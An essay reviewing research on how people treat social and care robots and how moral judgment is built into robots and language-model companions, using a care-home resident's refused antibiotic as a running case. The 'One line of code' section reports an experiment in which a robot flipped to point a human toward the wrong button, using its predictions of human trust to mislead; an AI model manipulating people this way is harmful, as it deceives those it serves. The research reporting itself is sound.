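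People behaved less generously towards artificial agents than towards humans, with an effect size of 0.65 across nine studies. For example, they gave away less in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money. They were also less morally engaged, acting less morally or feeling less guilt (0.38, across eight studies). But they trusted the agents about as much as they trusted humans, and disclosed about as much to them. They were also just as inclined to take the agents' advice or match their movements.

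This fits only half of what Damiano and Dumouchel say. People do seem to coordinate with machines much as they do with each other, but with less of the concern for the partner that usually accompanies coordination between humans. That isn't wrong in itself, since a program has no use for money. The review had too little variation to analyse whether people are more generous to a robot with a body than to a chatbot. The lack of generosity would be more worrying if it carried over to how people then treat other humans.

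### The next person

Traeger also worked on the closest test of this. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) ran two online experiments with 4,171 Americans using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

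Participants played ten rounds with one partner and then ten with another. The researchers told some participants that the first partner was a bot and others that it was a person. In fact it was always a simple program, so that both groups faced the same behaviour. The second partner was almost always a real person, and participants knew this.

People cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, and then cooperated less with their next partner, who was human. In the first experiment, starting with a bot roughly halved the odds of cooperating with the new partner, but some of these participants suspected that the new partner was also a bot. In the second experiment, the researchers changed how they paired people, and those who had started with a bot were no longer more suspicious than the others. Their odds of cooperating were still about a quarter lower, which is probably the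 better estimate of the effect.

The first partner's behavior also affected how people treated the next one. Some of the programs played tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the participant's previous move. People who had played with such a partner cooperated more with the next person than people whose first partner had moved at random. People whose first partner had always defected cooperated less as the second game went on. These effects did not differ significantly between people who thought their first partner was a bot and those who thought it was a human. In the second experiment, the benefit of a tit-for-tat partner had faded by the middle of the second game, while the harm from a selfish one persisted.

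Harrell and Traeger think that people feel less empathy for a bot and that this reduces their empathy for whoever they interact with next. Participants did report less empathy for a bot before they had played with it, and this partly accounted for their lower cooperation later. But everyone in the experiments started with either a bot or a supposed human, so it is unclear whether playing with a bot made people less cooperative or playing with a human made them more so. The difference matters for a care-home resident who would otherwise spend the morning alone, because only the first explanation suggests that a robot would make them less cooperative. The bot was also just a picture of a robot on a screen, and it never spoke.

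Conversation with a machine seems to have a similar effect. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people. Participants who had worked with an AI judged another person's work more harshly than those who had worked with a supposed human, even when they believed that the person they were judging would never see their rating.

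Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, suggest that when a machine seems to have emotions, people see machines and humans as more alike, and so come to think of humans more as they think of machines. In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were also slightly more willing to support giving factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale).

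In another experiment, Kim and McGill had 280 people read an article that either praised AI's emotional abilities or stressed their limits. The participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between a chance to win an Amazon gift card and a chance to win a Costco one. Of those who had read the article praising AI's abilities, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. The enthusiastic article may simply have made people keener on a technology company.

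If Kim and McGill are right, the emotionally expressive robots that most interest Damiano and Dumouchel could make people a little more callous. But the effect reversed when the researchers told participants that Atlas also had superhuman senses, such as X-ray vision. Participants given this description thought of others as more human after watching Atlas dance than after watching it do parkour. Apparently a robot does less harm when it is obviously a different kind of thing from a person. This favours Damiano and Dumouchel's idea of the robot as a new kind of partner over attempts to build a substitute human. It may also favour robotic seals, though nobody in these experiments lived with a robot.

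### Cruelty to robots

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the other two, people laughed at a robot, kicked it and pushed it over. The robot was a humanoid in one of these videos and a simpler two-legged machine in the other. Viewers were about 1.1 points angrier about the treatment of the humanoid and the two-legged machine than about the treatment of the spider-like robot, on a scale where the average answer was 3.8.

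The researchers also measured how much weight viewers gave to care and fairness, compared with loyalty, authority and purity. They called those who leaned towards care and fairness "high in progressivism". Both groups mostly denied that tearing up the spider raised any moral issue, and both found the kicking disturbing. Those low in progressivism tended to explain their disapproval by talking about the kickers' character, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Those high in progressivism also condemned the kickers' character, but they expressed more sympathy for the robot, and some thought that robots should have legal protection if they ever became sentient.

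Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's likeness to a human determines whether people care about its treatment, and that people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. The second conclusion depends on the team's reading of the written answers, because the statistical test found no significant interaction between robot type and moral outlook. The first is weakened by the fact that the videos showed different acts. One viewer supposed that the person dismantling the spider was running a test, whereas nobody could mistake laughing and kicking for one. People may have been angry more because of the bullying than because of the robot's shape.

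People may also condemn cruelty to a robot and still take part in it. *Improving the acceptability of social robots* cites a study by Bartneck and Keijsers in which people judged the abuse of a robot to be as immoral as the abuse of a human. Yet Bartneck and other colleagues had earlier repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports that every participant obeyed the experimenter and gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In Milgram's best-known version, with an actor as the victim, about two thirds of people did so.

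Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, describe two ways that mistreating a chatbot might affect how people treat each other. A man who comes home angry and insults his chatbot might feel relieved and be gentler with his family. Or he might be practising, and insult his family more readily the next time. Guingrich and Graziano think the evidence so far favours the second possibility.

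Direct tests with robots, however, seem to be very rare. Researchers would have to get some people to mistreat a robot and others to treat it well, then compare how the two groups treated a human. Many of Harrell and Traeger's participants did exploit a bot that always cooperated. But the analysis adjusted for how each participant had treated the first partner, to isolate the partner's effect, so it can't show whether exploiting the bot made people more exploitative. The view that cruelty to robots spreads to humans is plausible, and many of Yang's viewers held it, but for now it relies mainly on analogy.

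### Loneliness

The evidence that robots relieve loneliness is somewhat better. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of research on assistive devices, lists two studies in which people felt less lonely with Paro. It also lists three in which Paro stabilised or improved people's quality of life, apparently over seven to ten weeks. These results are more encouraging than the fading pleasure in the Australian trial, though the studies measured different things.

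Other companions relieve loneliness by talking. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (Laban, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot, by video call during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants reported better wellbeing and came to see Pepper as more empathic and competent. People caring for relatives or friends responded similarly in a follow-up study. Pepper appeared only on a screen, so its physical presence can't have been essential.

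Laban and colleagues also cite experiments that found no significant difference between meeting a robot in person and on a screen, although they acknowledge that other studies did find one. Findings about conversational companions may therefore apply to robots with bodies when the benefit comes from the conversation. We can learn little from them about Paro, which can't hold a conversation and which people like to hold in their laps. A voice on a phone also can't sit in a common room for neighbours to gather around, as a robot can.

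People can also become too attached to robots. Many of those who talked to Pepper missed it when the study ended, and some asked for more meetings. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the time that vulnerable people spend with such robots, planning how the relationship will end, and presenting the robot as a coach or assistant rather than a friend. However, in a study they cite by Jeong and colleagues, a robot that acted as a companion in people's homes improved their wellbeing more than one that acted as a coach. Acting as a companion may therefore make a robot both more helpful and harder to give up.

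A fall in loneliness also doesn't show how a person gets on with others. A resident might feel less lonely because her neighbours talk to her more when she has Paro, or because Paro's company means she no longer minds that they don't talk to her. She could give the same answers to a questionnaire in both cases. Damiano and Dumouchel would welcome the first but regard the second as an escape from other people. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to count her conversations as well as ask how she feels.

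### Lasting effects and character

It is now fairly well established that robots affect people's conduct in the short term, at least in a robot's company or a few minutes afterwards. Claims about long-term effects need a follow-up like the one in the Australian trial, where Moyle and colleagues found no lasting benefit five weeks after the sessions with Paro had ended.

Even a lasting effect need not be a change of character. Aristotle thought of a virtue as a settled disposition that a person brings to new situations and acts on for the right reasons. Suppose the coffee robot at Ølby, the Danish care centre, brings a resident to the common room every morning for two years. If the robot breaks down and she goes back to drinking coffee alone in her room, it changed only her routine. If she starts fetching coffee for her neighbours, and is also kinder to a new carer who has never seen the robot,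 it may have changed her character.

Damiano and Dumouchel's hope of moral growth is a claim about character in this sense, and so is the fear that a sex robot with a rape option will make its users worse men. To test either, researchers would have to follow people for months or years, compare them with similar people who had no robot, and observe them when no robot was present. They would also need to examine people's reasons, because a man might be polite to his companion robot, and then to his wife, only because he has learnt that both stop co-operating when he shouts.

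## Building moral judgment into a robot

Paro, the robotic seal, needs no moral judgment because it can do little except move and coo. But a robot that hands out medicine will eventually encounter a patient who refuses a dose, and whatever it does next, even if it just leaves, will be good or bad for her. The robot's designers must either decide in advance how it should respond or give it a way to work that out.

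Suppose Margaret, who is 81 and lives in a care home, has a chest infection. A robot brings her an antibiotic at six in the evening, and she says she won't take it.

### Five abilities

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argue that any robot that works with people, helps them or looks after them must have moral competence, which they divide into four components. Their later paper, *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, lists five. The list describes what ordinary people expect of each other, and so what they will probably expect of a robot. Malle and Scheutz don't claim that it captures "true" moral competence.

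The robot first needs a system of norms. People's norms include concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers), broader principles (be polite to old people) and abstract values (respect). People's surroundings and their relationships determine which norms apply and which matter most. If Margaret is in her bedroom when she refuses the tablet, the main norm might be that nobody should bully a competent adult into treatment. If she is in the dining room, the robot should also avoid discussing her infection in front of the neighbours.

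The robot also needs a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, people's good and bad qualities, violations and those who commit them, and responses such as blaming and forgiving. If Margaret tells the robot, "You promised not to nag me," it will not recognize the accusation unless its software connects "promised" with an obligation.

If Margaret adds that a carer hid yesterday's tablet in her jam, the robot would need moral judgment. It would have to recognise that tricking someone into taking medicine violates a norm. To judge how much blame the carer deserves, it would also have to consider whether she did it intentionally, why, and what she could have done instead. Malle and Scheutz give the example of a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge that she meant to, but learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room suggests otherwise.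 Likewise, the carer might have prepared the jam for another resident, who had asked for it, and mixed up the plates.

Malle and Scheutz see no need for the robot to feel anything while it judges, since people can make moral judgments without much emotion. But it may have to express emotion. If it calmly told Margaret that the carer deserved a moderate amount of blame, she might reasonably be upset by its tone.

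Acting morally is a separate ability from recognising violations. Young children, for example, notice many violations of norms that they struggle to follow themselves. The robot would have to identify its options, such as asking Margaret for her reason, coming back in an hour or telling a nurse. It would then have to estimate and weigh their likely results, choose one, and be ready to reconsider if her temperature rose. Malle and Scheutz think this requires neither free will in any deep sense nor the ability to feel Margaret's pain.

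The last ability is moral communication. If the robot tells the nurse about the refusal, it should be able to give Margaret its reason, such as that her infection could get worse overnight. If it accidentally drops her tablet down the sink, she will want to know the cause instead. It should also be able to tell when to keep quiet. Malle and Scheutz expect people to see robots as low in status and to resent criticism from them. The robot might therefore say nothing to the carer about the jam unless the trick had put Margaret in danger.

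A robot could have some of these abilities without the others. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and at least one of the other four abilities. This standard is low enough that a toy that shouted "That's cheating!" at the right moments might meet it.

Norms are the hardest part to supply. In their later chapter *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz say that nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots will have to learn them. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle describes two ways children learn norms. They notice what people usually do and how strongly others react when somebody does something else, and adults tell them the rules. A robot has no childhood, so Malle suggests showing it films and television, with people to correct its conclusions. A care robot's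 limited role would help, since it would not need to know, for example, how to behave in a kindergarten.

Malle holds that a robot should learn the norms of its community. But if the carers in Margaret's home routinely hide tablets in jam and nobody objects, a robot that learned by watching them would learn that this is normal. Somebody would still have to decide which of the home's habits it should copy.

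### Blaming the robot

People seem to hold robots to norms. Malle and Scheutz cite *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues. Forty students each played a game with a robot called Robovie for a prize of 20 dollars. Robovie misjudged how well they had done, so they did not get the prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held the robot at least partly accountable. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person, but more than a vending machine.

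Malle and Scheutz also worked on an experiment about conflicting norms, *Sacrifice one for the good of many?* (2015). In two online studies, 316 people read about a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, could save the miners by switching the train to a side track, where it would kill one man. People expected the robot to make the switch more than the repairman, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. They blamed the repairman more for making the switch than for doing nothing.

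This complicates the plan to teach robots human norms. A robot that had learned from films how a decent repairman behaves might still do things that people would excuse in a repairman but blame a robot for. The implications for Margaret are less clear, because someone who wants a robot to minimise deaths in a mine may not want it to pester an old woman to protect her lungs.

Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025) review later research in *Artificial Moral Agents* and report that people often react to a machine's mistakes with the same anger and blame as to a human's. If the harm seems intentional, people often blame the machine as well as its developers and the company. Malle and Scheutz regard blame as a way of teaching, because it gives the offender a reason not to repeat the offence. Margaret's scolding can't teach the robot to stop nagging unless it changes something in the robot's software.

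### A principle learned from ethicists

Engineers had begun to build parts of this competence before Malle and Scheutz published their list. One of the first systems dealt with almost exactly Margaret's situation. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advised health workers whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

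They had started with a simpler program, Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action affected, the user estimated the pleasure or displeasure from 2 to −2, and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The team abandoned this approach because it could recommend killing one person to save five.

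The team turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. They wanted a program to work out a method for deciding this from cases on which ethicists agree.

MedEthEx considers three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Suppose Margaret refuses the antibiotic because a neighbour has told her, wrongly, that it causes memory loss. Her infection would probably do her some harm without it, but not severe harm. The user's answers would then give these scores:

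| Option | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept her refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous. For that, she must understand her situation and be reasonably free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. Margaret's refusal rests on a false rumour, so accepting it scores only +1.

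The program then subtracts the second row from the first. Trying again is ahead by 2 on harm and by 2 on benefit, and behind by 2 on autonomy. To decide whether this is enough, MedEthEx uses a principle that it learned from four training cases:

- A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept this.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours about its safety. The doctor should accept this too.
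- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed. The doctor should try again.

The learning technique, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that fit all the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. The resulting rule is that trying again is right if it scores no more than 2 points below accepting the decision on autonomy, and either at least 1 point above it on avoiding harm or at least 3 points above it on benefit. This means a health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

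Margaret's case meets the condition on harm, so the advice is to try again. If she had refused because of a lifelong religious belief, trying again would have scored 3 points lower on autonomy than accepting her refusal, and the advice would have been to accept it, even if the infection might kill her. The advice would also have been to accept her refusal if the medicine had been a cough syrup that could only make her a little more comfortable, because the two options would have scored the same on harm and trying again would have scored only 2 points higher on benefit.

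In these dilemmas, harm and benefit can each be at one of three levels, and the decision can be fully autonomous or not, which makes 18 possible cases. Under the principle, the right response is to accept the refusal in 11 cases and to try again in 7. Anderson and colleagues report that after training on four cases, the principle gave the correct answer in the other 14. The test is limited because they took the correct answers from a book by two bioethicists and from their own team's ethicist.

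The user also has to make much of the moral judgment. Deciding whether Margaret's refusal is fully autonomous is harder than the arithmetic that follows, and MedEthEx can only help with questions that guide the user towards a score. Another limit is that it offers just two options. In the cough syrup case, it would recommend leaving Margaret with her false belief, though a nurse could correct the rumour in one sentence and still accept her answer.

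MedEthEx only gave advice. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes a version called EthEl, which ran on a small humanoid robot, the Nao. EthEl decided when to remind a patient to take her medicine and whether to report her to a supervisor if she refused. A doctor entered the time of the dose, how much harm missing it could do, how many hours that harm would take, and similar figures for the benefit of taking it. As time passed, the scores for reminding and reporting rose until the learned principle favoured one of them.

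The Andersons treated reporting a patient as equivalent to a doctor trying again. But a doctor who tries again keeps the conversation between doctor and patient, whereas if EthEl reports Margaret, someone else learns what she has done. None of the three duties directly covers this loss of privacy.

### A robot that simulates the consequences

Winfield's group in Bristol took a different approach, in which a robot predicts what will happen before it acts. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, A, had a goal on the far side. Another, H, stood in for a human who couldn't see the hole.

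Every half second, software simulated about 30 possible next actions for A and where A and H would be as a result, up to ten seconds ahead. It then rated how dangerous each action would be for A and for H. In the team's simplified example, 0 means safe and 10 means a fall into the hole. If A stands still, A scores 0, but H falls in and scores 10. If A moves into H's path, they collide at low speed and score 4 each. When all A's options are equally safe for H, A protects itself. Otherwise it takes the option that is least dangerous for H, which in this example is the collision.

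A always avoided the hole when it was alone in the arena. When H was heading for the hole, A intercepted H in every run and then continued to its goal. The researchers then added a second "human", H2, which was heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. In the other runs, A saved neither because it kept turning between them until it was too late. Winfield (2014) called this "dithering" on his blog. When A did save one, it was largely because small differences in timing made the danger to one robot show up first.

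The designers could have prevented the dithering by making A stick with its first choice. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests a similar solution for a machine stuck between two duties, which is that it could choose either one when time runs out.

Winfield didn't claim that an ethicist would call A ethical. Cameras above the arena tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations. The programmers had described the arena to the software in advance, so A couldn't have coped with a change in its surroundings. Winfield explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that consequences are practical to work with because a simulation can estimate them, while it is much harder to see how to build in duties or virtues. Estimating consequences by simulation is plausible for collisions, but in Margaret's case the software would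 have to predict the course of an infection over several days and how she would feel about a robot that kept coming back.

### One line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) later showed, in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, that a helpful robot of this kind differs little from a harmful one. They set up a game with two Naos, one of which again played the human. The human had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other Nao knew the correct button. It could walk to either button itself, point to either one, or do nothing.

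About once a second, the helper's software predicted where both players would end up after each of these five actions, and scored each player's position with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the player's distance from the wrong button in metres. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away from it. The software then chose the action with the highest value, and a single line of code determined whose score counted:

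- With the human's score, the robot was helpful. It waved and pointed whenever the human headed for the wrong button, and otherwise did nothing.
- With its own score, the robot became competitive and went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did.
- With the human's score multiplied by −1, the robot became aggressive. If the human was heading for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one.

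The aggressive robot gained nothing from this. It used the same predictions as the helpful robot, including the prediction that the human would trust its advice. The second Nao was programmed to always follow that advice, so the experiment doesn't show how easily people would be fooled. But it shows that a robot can use its knowledge of a person for any goal. A care robot that can tell which arguments would persuade Margaret to take her antibiotic could use the same ability to sell her a more expensive model.

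Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if they didn't match, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineers can't prevent such misuse and that it should be addressed through governance backed by legislation.

### Refusing a command

A robot may also need to refuse an order. Vanderelst and Winfield count a 2015 paper by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, *"Sorry, I can't do that"*, among the early proposals for ethical robots. Before obeying a spoken command, their robot checked whether it knew how to do the action, whether it was physically able to, whether the time was right given its other goals, whether the speaker had the authority to ask, and whether the action would violate a norm. If any check ruled out the action, the robot refused and said why.

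Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao robot on a table. When a person told it to walk off the edge, it refused because that was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked.

This reasoning would be useful if Margaret's son told the care robot to crush her antibiotic into her tea. The robot might know how to do it and be free to, but it could refuse because he has no authority over her treatment, or because nobody should give a competent adult medicine in secret. If the robot gave its reason, he could also correct anything it had misunderstood.

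However, the Nao on the table had to accept what the person told it. If the son replied that the doctor had agreed, the care robot would need to decide whether to believe him, and it couldn't do that from the conditions alone. The programmers also had to supply the norms, so the robot could only object to things they had thought of.

### How far the systems reach

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had given real robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. Sharkey reviewed the systems that had been built and found that each worked only in a narrow setting. A robot could keep others out of a dangerous area or decide whether to insist on a dose of medicine, but it couldn't do both, let alone recognise a new kind of moral problem.

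Systems that learned more of their ethics had the same limitation. Sharkey describes a program by Riedl and Harrison that learned from stories written by online workers. In a simulated errand to fetch a drug for a sick person, it learned to obtain the drug legitimately instead of stealing it. The researchers hoped that a future system could learn from all the stories of a culture, but they had tested only one scenario, and they had chosen both the scenario and the rewards themselves.

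Sharkey also objects to calling such machines "ethical" when much of what they do is closer to ordinary safety. She suggests that Winfield's robots belong with cash machines among Moor's implicit ethical agents, because they deal with one specific situation and can't justify their decisions. MedEthEx can at least state the principle behind its advice, but it too handles only one kind of situation. Sharkey recommends keeping robots out of roles that demand moral competence, but the narrowness of the early systems isn't enough by itself to support that conclusion.

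The Andersons think it is reasonable to start with narrow domains. In 2021, Susan Anderson expected that machines would work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, each with a limited number of duties to consider. She also argued that a robot never needs to work out whether a situation is a moral one, because in any situation some actions are better than others, and the robot can apply its principle to all of them. This might be enough for a robot that only hands out tablets, but it would not help one whose principle left out something important, such as Margaret's privacy.

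Reiter and colleagues report that researchers still generally test more recent prototypes in controlled environments, and that almost none of these systems let users influence the output. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, have become another possible source of moral judgment. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* evaluates them on cases of patient autonomy like Margaret's.

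### Who may break a rule

Damiano and Dumouchel argue in *Living with Robots* that fixed rules eventually fail in social life, and that only a few people may have the power to override them, as in an army. Better engineering might produce a robot with many more rules, but both objections would still apply.

Sharkey discusses a military example of the problem, the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed to block any attack that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The philosopher Andreas Matthias replied that these rules are often unclear. The rules for Kosovo, for example, allowed soldiers to use force against someone "about to commit an act which endangers life", which requires judging what that person intends. Matthias also pointed out that the military could override the governor if it considered the need great enough, so "ethical advisor" would be a better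 name. Unlike a soldier, who might refuse an immoral order, a robot with this governor could not question its commands.

According to Baron, the book suggests that it might be better to give military robots some leeway, along with artificial empathy to deter them from atrocities. For social robots, Damiano and Dumouchel also argue that people will stop taking a robot seriously as a partner if it can only repeat what its rules say. Suppose the care robot has to offer Margaret her antibiotic at six, when she is on the phone to her dying sister. A carer would wait in the corridor. If the robot rolled in and held out the tablet, it would be following its rule, but Margaret would probably conclude that there was no point in explaining anything to it.

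The argument that overrides concentrate power is less convincing in a care home than in an army. Designers and managers choose how many people can override a rule, so Margaret could have the authority to postpone a dose, a nurse to cancel it and the doctor to change the prescription. Letting the robot use its own judgment doesn't prevent power from being concentrated, because somebody has to shape that judgment. A company that trained the judgment of ten thousand care robots would have more influence over their patients than any ward manager, and the patients would find that influence harder to notice.

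Fixed rules also help protect people who can't easily defend themselves. If a robot has a strict rule against hiding medicine in food, Margaret's daughter can read the rule and complain if the robot breaks it. This matters even more if Margaret develops dementia and can't report what happened. A robot that can reconsider its rules may do so when it shouldn't, as when a stranger promises to catch it.

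Engineers can inspect some rules more thoroughly than a relative could. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield modelled the rescue robot's decision-making and used model checking, in which software systematically examines the states a system can reach. They verified that the model would choose actions that kept humans out of danger whenever it could. The Andersons value explicit principles for a similar reason. Michael Anderson doubts that anyone will ever guarantee ethical behaviour from systems built by deep learning, because they arise "in a black-box fashion" from data that nobody has vetted.

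But a proof that a robot follows its priorities doesn't show that those priorities are right. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they take the priorities as already settled by somebody else. They also say their language is too simple for many situations, particularly in the home, where a robot may have to weigh a person's privacy against the need to report something, as in the case of Margaret's refusal.

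Much of the disagreement disappears if a robot can question a rule but not break it. The care robot could notice that Margaret is on the phone and ask the nurse whether the dose can wait ten minutes. If this happened every Tuesday, it could suggest a different time. It would think about the rules and occasionally challenge them, like the robots Baron describes, and Margaret's daughter could still rely on the robot to follow them.

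Malle begins his Robohub article with a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine while the supervising doctor is unavailable. A robot bound by a strict rule could leave him in agony for hours, but a robot with leeway could misjudge the dose and kill him. A human nurse usually can't exceed a prescription either, but she can keep calling until she reaches another doctor, stay with the patient, and tell the hospital the next day that its arrangements left a man in pain. A robot could also make the calls and the complaint without needing permission to break any rule.

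## Companions that run on language models

MedEthEx advised health workers on refusals of treatment. It had a principle that applied when Margaret refused her antibiotic, but it could not advise on any other subject. A robot that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can discuss her refusal, her feud with a neighbour and whether her son should sell her house. The model learns to do this by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Its developers then train it further to answer in ways they approve of.

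### From a remark to a movement

Suppose Margaret pushes the tablet away and says, "Those make me sick." Speech recognition software turns her words into text. The language model may also receive images from the robot's camera, or descriptions of them written by other software.

The robot's software combines all this into a prompt, the text the model works from. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) used a typical prompt for a simulated hospital robot. It described the robot's role and 11 skills, such as picking up an object. It then listed the people and objects in the room and their locations, including three patients, a nurse, a visitor and several medical devices, and ended with a person's instruction.

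The model responds with words, a plan or both. For Margaret, it might produce the sentence "I'll ask the nurse whether something else would suit you better" and select the skill for going to a location, with the nurse's desk as the destination. Conventional software turns the selected skill into wheel movements and reports whether they succeeded, and the model then selects the next step.

Other designs give the model less freedom. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes one called SayCan, in which the model only estimates how likely each action on a fixed list is to advance the task. The paper also mentions a counselling robot that used a language model to select its gestures and facial expressions. iCat's programmers had to write rules for when it should look sorry for a child, whereas a language model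 can determine this from the conversation.

### Where moral judgment enters

Much of a companion's moral judgment comes from training. People write constantly about what others should and shouldn't have done, so a model that predicts their writing well picks up many of their norms. Developers then reward the answers they prefer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also trains them on a "constitution", a document about the values and character it wants them to have. Lazar defends this approach in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* for much the same reason that Malle and Scheutz wanted robots to learn norms, which is that nobody could list them all in advance.

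*Governing AI through character* (2026), a study of Anthropic's public texts, calls it "moral compression" when a company turns many people's conflicting moral views into a principle, a label or a score. The company needs these to train a model, but in making them it also decides which disagreements to preserve. People Margaret has never heard of have already made many of the robot's moral choices before it meets her.

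The companion's manufacturer can add written instructions to the prompt, such as "Never discuss a resident's health in front of visitors." These instructions are easy to read and change, but the model may misinterpret or fail to follow them.

Finally, separate software can check a plan before the robot carries it out. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes one such program, RoboGuard, which converts general safety goals into constraints for the current situation and alters plans that violate them. If the goal is to prevent falls, for example, RoboGuard might stop the robot from leaving a resident's walking frame across the room.

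Margaret's daughter could read the rule that MedEthEx had learned and work out what the system would recommend. She can't do this with a language model, because nobody has written down how it weighs Margaret's privacy against the health of her lungs. If she asks it, its fluent answer may not describe what determines its behaviour. Moor proposed judging a robot's competence by the reasons it gives. That was a sensible test when producing good reasons was hard, but Lazar points out that current models can easily justify either side of a problem. People therefore have to learn a companion's norms largely by testing its behaviour.

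### Whom the robot helps first

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested how language models would choose between people or groups who both need a robot's help. Its nine scenarios, three each for care, education and public services, used settings drawn from reviews that together covered about 8,000 studies of social robots. For each setting, one scenario compared a larger group with a smaller one, one a younger person with an older one, and one a person of higher status with one of lower status. In an age scenario, a companion robot could comfort either a child or a grandparent, and the one it left would be distressed all night. In a status scenario, a rehabilitation robot had to choose between a chief executive and a homeless patient.

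They gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four styles of prompt and ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

The comparison data came from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It collected about 40 million decisions from some 2.3 million people. The survey's website rates the strength of each country's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0. Japanese participants still preferred to spare more people, but less strongly than participants from any of the other 116 countries.

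Ng and Kasneci asked whether the models put the countries in the same order as the survey. If a model helped the larger group in 90 of 100 runs in English and 70 of 100 in Japanese, that pair of countries agreed with the survey. If the numbers were the other way round, the pair disagreed, and if they were equal, it was a tie. The overall score is

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs,

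which runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for a perfect match. Across 864 pairs it was only 0.086. Mistral Large did best, with 0.315, and the others scored between −0.051 and 0.069.

The country often made no difference to the models' choices. When the choice was between a larger and a smaller group, nearly half of the results were the same in all four countries, usually because the model helped the larger group every time.

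Ng and Kasneci report that the models were calibrated nearly twice as well for the two Western languages as for Chinese and Japanese. For this, a result had to put the country in roughly the right place relative to the other three, and the model also had to favour the same side as the country's population in at least half of its runs. Their figures allow a comparison with and without the second condition:

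| Country and language | Right order, same side as population | Right order, opposite side | Right order in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 31% | 8% | 39% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 32% | 8% | 40% |
| China, Chinese | 19% | 18% | 37% |
| Japan, Japanese | 17% | 27% | 44% |

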